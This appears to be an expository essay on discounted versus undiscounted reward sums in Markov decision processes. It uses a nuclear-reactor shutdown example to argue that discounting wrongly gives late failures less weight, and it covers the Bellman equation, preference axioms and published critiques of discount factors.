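# Adding up rewards without discounting when a failure is equally bad at any time

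## Reward streams, policies and discount factors

A person or automatic controller operating a nuclear reactor must shut it down whenever its condition requires it. Failing to do so is as bad at step 10,000 as at step 1. Comparing two ways of operating the reactor therefore requires adding up failures over a long and perhaps endless future. Sequential decision theory has several rules for doing this, and the most common one gives later outcomes less weight than earlier ones.

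### A plant with three states

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and each step has a reward rₜ. The reward is −1 if the plant fails to shut down when its condition requires it, and 0 otherwise. The sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, … is the reward stream. If the plant fails only at step 2, the stream is 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, …. Some authors count losses instead, where the loss is minus the reward, so one failure is a loss of 1.

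The plant's reward stream depends partly on the operator and partly on chance. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers began to use in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition.

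A small model of the reactor has three states: running, safely shut down, and failed. While the plant runs, a condition that requires shutdown arises with probability 0.1 at each step. The operator can check the instruments carefully, missing one such condition in ten, or quickly, missing one in five. With the careful check, a running plant is still running at the next step with probability 0.90, safely shut down with probability 0.09, and failed with probability 0.01. With the quick check, these probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Moving from running to failed gives a reward of −1. The shutdown and failed states are absorbing, meaning that the plant never leaves them, and they give no further reward, so the total includes at most one failure.

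The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system itself. If a pump becomes less reliable with age, the three states above are too coarse, but a modeller can restore the assumption by adding the pump's age to the state, which makes the model larger.

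A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In general, the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may be random. Under a stationary policy, the choice depends only on the current state, and a stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. In the three-state plant, the choice of action matters only while the plant is running, so there are in effect two stationary deterministic policies, always checking carefully and always checking quickly.

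The operator's policy and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each reward stream is. A policy's expected total is the average of the streams' totals, weighted by their probabilities. With careful checks, the plant is still running at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ and then fails at that step with probability 0.01, so the expected reward at step t is −0.01 × 0.9ᵗ.

### How long the process lasts

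A problem has a finite horizon if it stops after a number of steps known in advance. An example is a reactor licensed for exactly 14,600 daily checks (forty years). The reward stream is a finite list, so its total always exists. However, the value of a given state depends on the date, because less can go wrong when fewer steps remain.

The three-state plant instead ends at a random time. Each step takes it out of the running state with probability 0.1, so it runs for ten steps on average, but there is no upper limit. The chance that it is still running after a hundred steps is about 1 in 38,000. Boutilier and colleagues call such problems indefinite-horizon problems, and note that they do not in general reduce to finite-horizon problems unless the number of steps has a known bound. The absorbing states still allow us to treat them as infinite-horizon problems, because the reward stream continues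 for ever but contains only zeros after the process ends.

Other processes never end. Suppose the plant spends one step out of service after each safe shutdown or failure, then runs again. Failures can now accumulate without limit, and there is no last step at which to count them.

### Three ways to score a policy

To compare streams, it is usual to turn each of them into a single number. Three rules are in common use:

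- The discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward at step t thus has weight γᵗ. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.
- The undiscounted sum is the limit of r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ as n grows, if there is a limit. Every step has the same weight.
- The long-run average is the limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n, that is, of the mean reward per step.

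Suppose a plant fails at step 2, returns to service, fails again at step 4 and never fails after that. Its reward stream is 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0, …. The undiscounted sum is −2, which is minus the number of failures. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is −0.81 − 0.6561 = −1.4661. The mean reward is −0.4 over the first five steps and −0.002 over the first thousand. It approaches 0 as the number of steps grows, so the long-run average is 0.

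Whenever the undiscounted sum of rewards is finite, the long-run average is zero, because a fixed total is spread over more and more steps. More generally, rewards received during any finite stretch of time don't affect the average. In an example from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Decision Processes*, receiving $1,000,000 and then $1 at every step has the same long-run average as receiving nothing at first and then $1 at every step.

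The score of a policy is the expected value of the chosen number. In the three-state plant, the undiscounted score of careful checking is −0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.01/0.1 = −0.1. Since at most one failure can occur, this is minus the probability that the plant ever fails. Quick checking scores −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the term for each step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ, and the scores become −0.01/0.19 ≈ −0.053 for careful checking and about −0.105 for quick checking. The long-run average is 0 for both policies, but it would differ between them if the plant returned to service after one step. An average cycle would then last eleven steps, ten running and one out of service, and the averages per step would be −0.1/11 ≈ −0.009 for careful checking and −0.2/11 ≈ −0.018 for quick checking.

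In economics, the discount factor is related to the interest rate. At a yearly rate i, a dollar now is worth as much as 1 + i dollars in a year, because its owner can invest it. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the process continues. Suppose that after every step an outside event ends the process with probability 1 − γ, whatever the operator does. The process survives t such chances of ending, and so yields the reward at step t, with probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted sum of this interrupted process therefore equals the discounted sum of the original one. According to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the original models of the 1950s worked this way. With γ = 0.99, such a process lasts 100 steps on average.

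The choice of −1 for a failure is a convention under all three rules. Multiplying every reward by a thousand would multiply every score by a thousand and leave the order of the policies unchanged.

### The Bellman equation

Finding the best policy by listing all possible streams is hopeless in all but the smallest models. The standard method, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s, relies on the fact that a discounted sum contains a smaller copy of itself:

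r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The bracket on the right is the discounted sum as it will look one step later. Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the best expected discounted sum that any policy can achieve from there. An operator who acts as well as possible now, and goes on doing so, gets the immediate reward plus γ times the value of whatever state comes next. Because the next state is uncertain, one averages over the possibilities, and then picks the action with the highest average. This is the Bellman equation:

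V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is an action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state, r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Each state has one such equation, and all the equations must hold simultaneously.

These equations are easy to solve for the three-state plant with γ = 0.9. In the failed state the equation is V(failed) = 0.9 × V(failed), so V(failed) = 0, and the value of the safely shut-down state is 0 for the same reason. For the running plant, the careful check gives −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(running) and the quick check gives −0.02 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(running). The careful check is better by 0.01 whatever V(running) is, so V(running) = −0.01 + 0.81 × V(running). The solution is −0.01/0.19, or about −0.053, which matches the earlier result from the infinite series. If we replace the maximum with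 the action that a given policy prescribes, solving the equation gives the value of that policy.

With a finite horizon, values can be computed backwards from the end without needing to discount. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, therefore allows γ = 1 for finite tasks and requires γ < 1 for the discounted sum in tasks that continue forever. If the plant's licence has one step left, the value of the running state is −0.01. With two steps left it is −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.01) = −0.019, and with three it is −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.019) = −0.0271.

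The solution of the equation also yields a policy, which in each state takes an action that achieves the maximum. Grand-Clément proves that in a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions this policy is optimal from every starting state, and that no policy can improve on it by remembering the past or by randomising. The proof considers an operator who follows some other policy for a number of steps and then receives the value V of the state reached. By the Bellman equation, each of those steps yields at most what the best action would, so the operator's total cannot exceed V at the start. As the number of steps grows, the discounted final value tends to zero and the total approaches the other policy's score, which therefore cannot exceed V either. The optimal policy need not be unique, since two actions may tie.

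### What a discount factor below 1 guarantees

Suppose no reward is larger than R in absolute value and the discount factor γ is less than 1. The discounted sum then lies between −R(1 + γ + γ² + …) and R(1 + γ + γ² + …). If S is the series in brackets, then S = 1 + γS, so S = 1/(1 − γ). Every discounted sum is therefore finite, and at most R/(1 − γ) in absolute value. A plant that fails at every step forever, with a reward of −1 each time, has a discounted sum of −10 if γ = 0.9 and −1,000 if γ = 0.999. The undiscounted sum of the same stream is minus infinity.

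Discounting also ensures that the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. Suppose d is the largest difference, across all states, between two bounded guesses at the state values. Inserting each guess into the right-hand side of the equation gives a new set of values. The immediate rewards are the same in both sets, so they cancel out when the two are compared. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and neither can picking the best action. The factor γ then narrows it to at most γd, which makes the operation a contraction. If both guesses were solutions, the operation would leave them unchanged, so d could be no greater than γd. Since γ is below 1, d would have to be zero, and the two solutions would be the same.

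The restriction to bounded solutions matters only when there are infinitely many states. For example, if the state is just the date and every reward is 0, the true value is 0 at every date, but the Bellman equation, V(t) = γV(t + 1), also has the solution V(t) = γ⁻ᵗ. This solution grows without limit, so it cannot be the true value, which is bounded by R/(1 − γ).

The contraction also gives a way to compute the solution, called value iteration. It starts from any guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. For the running plant, with the two absorbing states held at 0, a first guess of 0 leads to −0.01, then −0.0181, then −0.0247, and eventually converges to about −0.053. A first guess of −1 leads to −0.82, then −0.6742, and converges to the same value. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. To guarantee an error a thousand times smaller takes 66 rounds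 if γ = 0.9 and 6,905 rounds if γ = 0.999. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, observe that people often use a discount factor for this kind of mathematical convenience, not because they intrinsically prefer earlier rewards.

At γ = 1 the general argument fails, because multiplying the gap by 1 does not narrow it. The equation for the failed plant becomes V(failed) = V(failed), and every number is a solution. This is easy to fix in the three-state plant, where no reward can follow once the plant has stopped, so the two absorbing states must have the value 0. The equation for the running plant is then V(running) = −0.01 + 0.9 × V(running), whose only solution is −0.1, the undiscounted score of careful checking. Repeated insertion converges here too, because each insertion multiplies the gap by 0.9, the probability that the plant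 is still running at the next step.

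## The reactor case and what equal treatment of failures requires

The three-state plant is an example of the single-failure version of the reactor case, in which the first failure ends the process. In the repeated-failure version, engineers repair and restart the plant after each failure, so failures add up. Both versions use the same rewards. The case is an illustration and leaves out everything else that matters about a power station. For example, generating electricity earns no reward, so an operator who never starts the reactor gets the best possible score, 0.

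### What the undiscounted sum measures

In the single-failure version, the expected undiscounted sum is minus the probability of ever failing, as it was for the three-state plant. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove this for processes that end on reaching an "error state". They assign a cost of 1 to an error state and 0 to everything else, and add up the costs with a discount factor of 1. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure exceeds a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) notes the same result over a limited period, where the expected total cost up to step h is the probability that the process has become unsafe by then.

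In the repeated-failure version, the expected sum is minus the expected number of failures. That number is the sum of the probabilities of failing at each step, even if the failures are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) scores violations in a similar way, with a signal for each operating limit that is 1 at every step when the plant violates the limit and 0 otherwise.

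Suppose a plant fails with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, whatever happened before. If the first failure ends the process, the probability of ever failing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.632. If the plant returns to service after each failure, the expected number of failures is 1. Over ten steps the two figures are almost the same, 0.00996 and 0.01, because a second failure is very unlikely.

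The two versions can also rank policies differently. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of a single failure, and another a 2% chance of a hidden defect that would cause ten failures in a row. The second policy is better if the first failure ends the process, since its chance of failing is 2% instead of 10%. But it is worse if the plant keeps returning to service, since it then has an expected 0.2 failures instead of 0.1.

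### Why the weights must be equal

Suppose that the plant runs for T steps and that the value of a reward stream is a weighted sum, w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with one term for each step and any numbers as weights. If the only failure happens at step i, the value is −wᵢ, and if it happens at step j, the value is −wⱼ. If the two failures are equally bad, wᵢ = wⱼ. This is true of every pair of steps, so all T weights are equal. The common weight is positive because a failure is worse than no failure, and its size only sets the unit of measurement. Setting it to 1 gives the undiscounted sum.

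Comparing neighbouring steps is enough, since w₀ = w₁, w₁ = w₂ and so on make all the weights equal. Discounting gives the first two steps the weights 1 and γ, which are equal only if γ = 1. A discount factor of 0.9999 therefore violates the requirement, though by less than 0.9 does. The argument also applies to a process that never ends, as long as we swap only two steps at a time. It does not cover rearranging infinitely many steps at once.

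Boutilier and colleagues find it hard to justify counting future rewards less than present ones in many realistic problems, outside economics and processes that may stop at any moment. Radiation protection has a similar principle. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, guidelines of the UK National Radiological Protection Board give people living at any future time at least as much protection as those alive now. This is slightly weaker than equal treatment, because giving later people more weight would also satisfy it.

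### Other rules that ignore timing

The derivation above assumed that the score is a weighted sum. Many rules that are not weighted sums also ignore timing, so swapping two steps does not change the score. For example, one rule scores a stream by its worst single step, which is −1 if there is any failure and 0 otherwise. Another counts failures but stops at three.

By swapping steps repeatedly, we can turn any stream with N failures into any other stream of the same length with N failures. A rule therefore ignores timing exactly when its score depends only on N. Here are five such rules:

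| Rule | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | 0 | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Worst single step | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Count capped at three | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Each failure half as bad as the one before | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.998 |
| Each failure twice as bad as the one before | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1,023 |

All five rules give the same scores in the single-failure version, so the choice between them matters only when the plant can fail more than once.

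Engineers use the worst-step rule in safety problems. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) describes Bellman equations that track the worst penalty so far instead of a discounted sum, for applications where avoiding failure is necessary. But if a plant returns to service after a failure, its worst step is already −1, so the operator gains nothing by preventing the next failure. The capped count has the same problem after three failures.

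The doubling rule is a form of risk aversion. It ranks policies in the same order as an entropic risk measure, which averages an exponential function of the total and then takes a logarithm. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, apply such measures to undiscounted totals and show that a stationary policy can be optimal, whereas risk-averse problems with discounting often require complicated policies that depend on the past.

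### When two failures are twice as bad as one

The undiscounted sum also requires separability, which means that the harm a failure adds doesn't depend on what happens at other steps. The first failure lowers the score by 1. If every further failure lowers it by the same amount, N failures must score −N, so two failures are exactly twice as bad as one.

This makes a difference only when outcomes are uncertain. If the operator could choose the number of failures directly, the doubling rule and the undiscounted sum would give the same ranking, since fewer failures are always better under both. The rankings differ when the choice is between one certain failure and an even chance of two failures or none. Under the undiscounted sum, both options score −1. The gamble scores −1.5 under the doubling rule, which makes it worse than the certain failure, and −0.75 under the halving rule, which makes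 it better.

Separability is reasonable if each failure harms different people, and if the plant, its surroundings and the emergency services have recovered before the next one. But a second failure while the hospitals are still full could make the pair more than twice as bad as one failure, and a second may add little harm if the first has already forced everyone nearby to leave for good. The undiscounted sum also treats a 10% chance of one failure and a 1% chance of ten as equally bad, whereas a government that particularly fears a series of failures would prefer the 10% chance of one.

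### Two sets of axioms

Economists usually derive discounting from axioms about preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the standard derivation to Tjalling Koopmans in 1960. His axioms include stationarity and impatience. Under stationarity, postponing two options by the same amount of time doesn't change which of them a person prefers. Impatience means that a person would sooner have a reward now than the same reward later. The axioms together imply a single discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Anyone who thinks a failure is equally bad at every step will reject impatience. More recent axioms, however, allow the discount factor to vary.

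Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their axioms come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
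- Independence: mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms already give every history a utility, such that the better distribution is the one with the higher expected utility. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns adding a step t at the beginning of a history. If A is better than B by some amount, then t followed by A is better than t followed by B by γ(t) times that amount, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when the utility of step t followed by history h is

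u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This has the same form as a discounted sum, but the discount factor may differ from one transition to another, and it may equal 1. Suppose a coin toss decides between two histories, and an extra step will delay one of them. If the discount factor equals 1 everywhere, the fifth axiom means that the agent doesn't mind which one is delayed, even if it much prefers one history to the other. For the reactor, an uneventful step before a failure therefore makes the failure no less bad.

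Bowling and colleagues also prove that the discount factor is 1 everywhere exactly when the first four axioms and additivity hold. Additivity, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed as an axiom in 2022, is a kind of separability. It means that changing the beginning of a history doesn't affect preferences about what follows, even when other outcomes are possible. The capped count violates additivity because one more failure matters after a clean start but not after three failures.

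Ignoring timing requires less than this. Suppose the discount factor is 1 for every step without a failure and some number g for every step with one. Waiting then has no effect, and N failures have utility −(1 + g + g² + …), with N terms in the bracket. This is the undiscounted sum if g is 1, the halving rule if g is ½, and the worst-step rule if g is 0. All three satisfy the five axioms. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) uses this kind of discount factor to reward visits to desired states, discounting at each visit but not between visits. The doubling rule would need g = 2, which is outside the allowed range of 0 to 1.

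If the discount factor must be the same for every transition, only the undiscounted sum gives a failure the same weight whenever it occurs. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to this case and also allows the factor to be 1.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy the agent follows forever after. The first four axioms are again those of expected utility. Two more require that policies leading to identical processes be equally good, and that a preference between two plans stay the same once the agent has taken the action that precedes them. These six axioms already imply that the utility of a prospect is a reward plus a discount factor times the expected utility of the next prospect. The factor can depend on the state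 and the action and can be greater than 1.

Pitis gives an example to show that a single fixed discount factor is too restrictive. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can step down but not climb back up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Four mixed routes, which step down along the way, also have assigned utilities. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, fitting the rewards to the low path and the four mixed routes implies utilities of −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed discount factor below 1, although the original utilities don't seem irrational.

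The seventh axiom is horizon continuity. Suppose that the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility of doing this must approach the utility of never switching. Pitis differs from Bowling and colleagues on this axiom. In the reactor case, suppose that one policy never leads to a failure and that another leads to a certain failure at the next step. Following the safe policy for n steps and then switching has an undiscounted score of −1 for every n, while following the safe policy forever scores 0, so the undiscounted sum violates the axiom. With a discount factor γ below 1, the failure after n steps scores −γⁿ, which does approach 0. In this example, horizon continuity amounts to assuming that a failure hardly matters if it is late enough.

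The conflict disappears if the process is bound to end. The three-state plant will almost certainly have stopped within a hundred steps, so switching policies at that point has almost no effect on its score. Pitis proves that undiscounted rewards satisfy all seven axioms in episodic tasks (tasks that end).

Bowling and colleagues assume no such axiom. They compare the outcomes of two policies over longer and longer finite periods, and prefer a policy if it is at least as good for every period beyond some length. The always-safe policy is ahead by one failure over every period long enough to include the failure, and this gap need not shrink when the failure comes later. They describe this as just one simple way of handling infinite sequences and mention Pitis's axiom among the alternatives.

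Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild form of impatience that makes near-term outcomes meaningful when the future is infinite. Pitis also uses it to prove that if there is an optimal policy, there is an optimal stationary one. Neither use suggests that a late failure does less harm. The case for impatience is stronger for good outcomes. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* warns that indifference to timing can be catastrophic over an infinite lifetime, because an agent that doesn't mind when it collects a reward might postpone it forever. This argument doesn't apply to failures, since an operator wants to postpone those forever.

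### When the harm itself changes

One objection is that the harm of a failure may depend on when it happens. The amount of radioactive fuel in the reactor may change, a town may grow nearby, or doctors may get better at treating radiation injuries. If later failures do less harm, giving them less weight seems correct.

The usual reply is that such facts belong in the size of the loss. Suppose a failure is three times as harmful when the reactor is full of fuel as when it is nearly empty. We can include the amount of fuel in the state and set the loss to 3 when the reactor is full and 1 when it is nearly empty. Losses at different times still have equal weights, so failures in the same state are equally bad on any date. This is also more accurate than discounting, because the amount of fuel goes up and down and a town may grow, but γᵗ can only fall, by the same proportion at each step.

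*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) says that the risk of a calamity wiping out a project's benefits is separate from time preference and should be part of the project's uncertain payoff. In a Markov decision process, this risk belongs in the transition probabilities. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant γ may misrepresent the chance of stopping when that chance depends on the state or the action. For a reactor it does, because careless operation makes permanent closure more likely.

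However, this reply can also let discounting back in. Because medicine improves over the years, one might include the date in the state and let the loss depend on it. But then the loss at step t could be γᵗ, and the undiscounted sum of these losses would equal the old discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues do this in one version of their theorem, in which a designer supplies rewards that are already discounted and the agent adds them up. To avoid this, we must let the date affect the loss only through facts such as the available treatments. Someone who would still assign a smaller loss to the later of two failures with the same fuel, population and medicine has a time preference.

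Harm can also depend on the past, as when a second failure overwhelms hospitals that are still treating victims of the first, so the state must include a record of earlier failures. Even the capped count becomes an ordinary sum if the state records the number of failures and every failure after the third has a loss of 0. Any utility over histories becomes a sum if the reward for each step is the change in utility it causes. Bowling and colleagues note that calculating this reward generally requires a complete memory of the past. Pitis reduces the memory needed by treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences about the future. Even then, a process with finitely many states can turn into one with uncountably many. The sum also loses its original meaning, since two failures need no longer be twice as bad as one.

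The reply fails for limits on the probability of failure. Suppose a town grows near the plant, so the regulator lowers the permitted probability from 2% to 1%. The operator wants to produce as much electricity as possible within this limit. Plan A has a 1% probability of failure and an expected output of 100 units. Plan B has an expected output of 120 units, but its 1.5% probability of failure exceeds the limit, so the operator must choose plan A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the plant will run. Before the toss, the probabilities are 0.5% and 0.75%, both within the limit, and the expected outputs are 50 and 60 units, so the operator prefers plan B.

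This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can also violate continuity. Adding facts to the state doesn't help, because a state describes one course of events, whereas the limit applies to the probability of failure across all of them. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore sum the plant's output and its risk separately. Their algorithm maximises a weighted combination of the two sums, and gradually increases the weight on output until the risk exceeds the permitted level.

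## What discounting does to the reactor case

In reinforcement learning, where a computer program learns a policy by trial and error, 0.99 is a common discount factor. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, point out that it reduces a reward of 1 a thousand steps ahead to about 0.00004. With this discount factor, about 23,000 reactor failures at step 1,000 count as much as one at step 0, although each does just as much harm.

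### Late failures and early precautions

Suppose that a precaution at step 0 reduces the total reward by 0.01 and prevents an otherwise certain failure, which would reduce it by 1. Without discounting, the precaution is worth taking no matter when the failure would happen, because 0.01 is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, preventing a failure at step n is worth only 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.01002 for n = 458 and 0.00992 for n = 459. An operator who maximises the discounted sum therefore refuses the precaution if the failure is 459 or more steps ahead.

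The refusal does no harm if the operator can still take the same precaution later, when the failure is close, and prevent it. Discounting even favours waiting in that case, because it makes later costs smaller too. The problem arises with precautions that are possible only at the start, such as thicker concrete in the containment building, because it is too late to take them once the failure is close enough to matter.

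Discounting also lets a few early failures outweigh many late ones. Two failures that happen 69 or more steps later count for less than one failure now, because 2 × 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.9997. The same is true of ten failures at least 230 steps later, and of a thousand failures at least 688 steps later.

How severe the discounting is depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1% a year if each step is a year, and about 3,800% a year if each step is a day.

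### A small risk that never ends

The examples so far involve failures at known times, but discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies when failures are uncertain. Suppose, in the single-failure version of the case, that an operator finds a fault in a plant. If the operator leaves the fault alone, the plant has a constant hazard of 0.001, meaning that it fails with probability 0.001 at each step if it has not already failed. If the operator repairs the fault, the plant has a 10% risk of failure at step 0 and no risk after that.

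Without repair, the probability of no failure in the first n steps is 0.999ⁿ. It falls below one half after 693 steps and tends to zero, so the plant is certain to fail eventually. Without discounting, leaving the fault scores −1 and repairing it scores −0.1, so repair is better.

To find the discounted loss from leaving the fault, let p be the hazard. The first failure happens at step t with probability p(1 − p)ᵗ, and its loss has weight γᵗ. The expected discounted loss is therefore

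p + γp(1 − p) + γ²p(1 − p)² + … = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.001/0.01099 ≈ 0.091. The loss from repairing the fault is still 0.1, because that risk comes at step 0. With discounting, a policy that is certain to cause a failure therefore scores better than one that causes a failure with probability 0.1.

The same thing can happen in the repeated-failure version, where the plant returns to service immediately after each failure. Its expected discounted loss is then p/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for a hazard of 0.001, so an endless series of failures is as bad as a 10% risk of one failure. With a hazard of 0.0009, the loss is 0.09 and the endless series is preferred.

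### Raising the discount factor

A higher discount factor gives the right answer for this fault. With γ = 0.999, the expected discounted loss from leaving it is about 0.5, compared with 0.1 from repairing it, so the operator repairs it. But if the hazard is 0.0001, the loss from leaving it is again 0.091 and the operator leaves it, although failure is still certain eventually. The table gives the expected discounted loss from leaving the fault in the single-failure version.

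| Discount factor | Loss with hazard 0.001 | Loss with hazard 0.0001 | Operator leaves the fault if the hazard is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.00011 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.000011 |
| No discounting | 1 | 1 | never |

In general, leaving the fault has the smaller discounted loss if p is less than 0.1(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.1γ). This bound is positive for every γ below 1, so every fixed discount factor gives the wrong answer for some small enough hazard. For any fixed hazard, though, every discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right answer. For a hazard of 0.001, any γ above 0.991 is close enough. (Blackwell optimality, a criterion for ranking policies, requires a policy to be optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.) But a designer usually has to choose γ before knowing how small the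 hazards are.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for learning programs. The critical discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes, depends on how long actions take to have consequences, and this isn't known in advance. Setting γ very close to 1 would be safe, but most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1. The paper's example is a single choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. The larger reward is preferred only if γ is high enough, so changing γ changes the problem that the program solves.

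According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, the critical value of γ is hard to find even for someone who knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, and it differs between problems of the same family. In a small grid-navigation task it was about 0.83. Higher values slowed learning, and lower ones led to worse policies. Raising γ need not steadily improve the policy, because a policy can be optimal in two separate ranges of γ but not between them.

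### A goal the planner never reaches

Discounting can also make it optimal to put off a necessary action forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at position 0 and its goal is position 5. At each step it moves up or down by one, and a step from position x carries a penalty of x + 1. Moving down from 0 leaves it at 0. Once it reaches the goal, it stops and receives no further penalty.

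Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 at every step forever, so its undiscounted cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk costs 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 2.916 + 3.2805 ≈ 11.43, while staying costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best policy under this discounting is therefore to stay at 0 and never reach the goal.

A discount factor of 0.92 is high enough to send this robot to the goal, but it would be too low with some other penalties. Suppose a reactor has a small leak that does 0.001 of the harm of a failure at every step, and a permanent repair carries a one-time penalty of 0.11 on the same scale. With γ = 0.99, the discounted harm of the leak is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which is less than the repair penalty, so the operator never repairs it. Without discounting, the harm from the leak equals the repair penalty after 110 steps and keeps growing.

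Georgiev and colleagues accept that a carefully chosen discount factor can avoid the problem, but they regard discounting as a heuristic. They recommend adding up undiscounted costs in real units such as time, energy or money, and ending the process when it reaches the goal so that the total stays finite.

### Policies that are best from different states

Naik and colleagues also object to discounting in never-ending processes when a program cannot represent every possible policy. A policy is usually called optimal if its discounted score from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy exists if all policies are available. But large problems require function approximation, which replaces a complete table of states and actions with a compact formula, and the formula may be unable to express the optimal policy.

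For example, suppose an operator cannot tell from the instruments whether a plant is new or old, and so must use the same check on both. A thorough check might score higher when the plant starts out new, and a gentle check when it starts out old. The usual definition requires an optimal policy to score at least as high as any other from every starting state, so neither check is optimal.

One could give each policy a single score by weighting each state by the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. A process that starts in a random state chosen with these weights has the same expected reward r̄ at every step, so its discounted score is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so the discount factor doesn't affect their ranking, which depends only on the long-run average r̄. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the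 average directly.

This criticism has less force for a reactor whose starting state is known, because the discounted score from that state is a single number that can rank any set of policies. Naik and colleagues reply that such a score gives too much weight to the early part of the process, which is the same complaint made about late failures. Their alternative, the long-run average reward, doesn't solve the single-failure version either, because it is 0 for every policy when there is at most one failure.

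### Whether a later failure is better

An obvious objection to treating all failures alike is that most people would rather have a reactor fail in a thousand steps than today. This preference doesn't seem mistaken, since in the meantime the plant produces electricity and people live undisturbed.

These benefits belong in the rewards, just as changes in the harm itself do. Suppose each step of normal running is worth 0.0001, so 10,000 steps of electricity are worth as much as preventing one failure. A plant that fails at step 0 scores −1. If it runs for a thousand steps and then fails, it scores 1,000 × 0.0001 − 1 = −0.9. The second score is higher by 0.1, the value of the electricity, and the failure itself still counts as −1.

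With discounting at γ = 0.99, running the plant scores higher than never starting it. The thousand steps of running add about 0.01 and the failure at the end subtracts about 0.00004, for a total of about +0.00996, compared with 0 for never starting. Without discounting, never starting the plant is better by 0.9.

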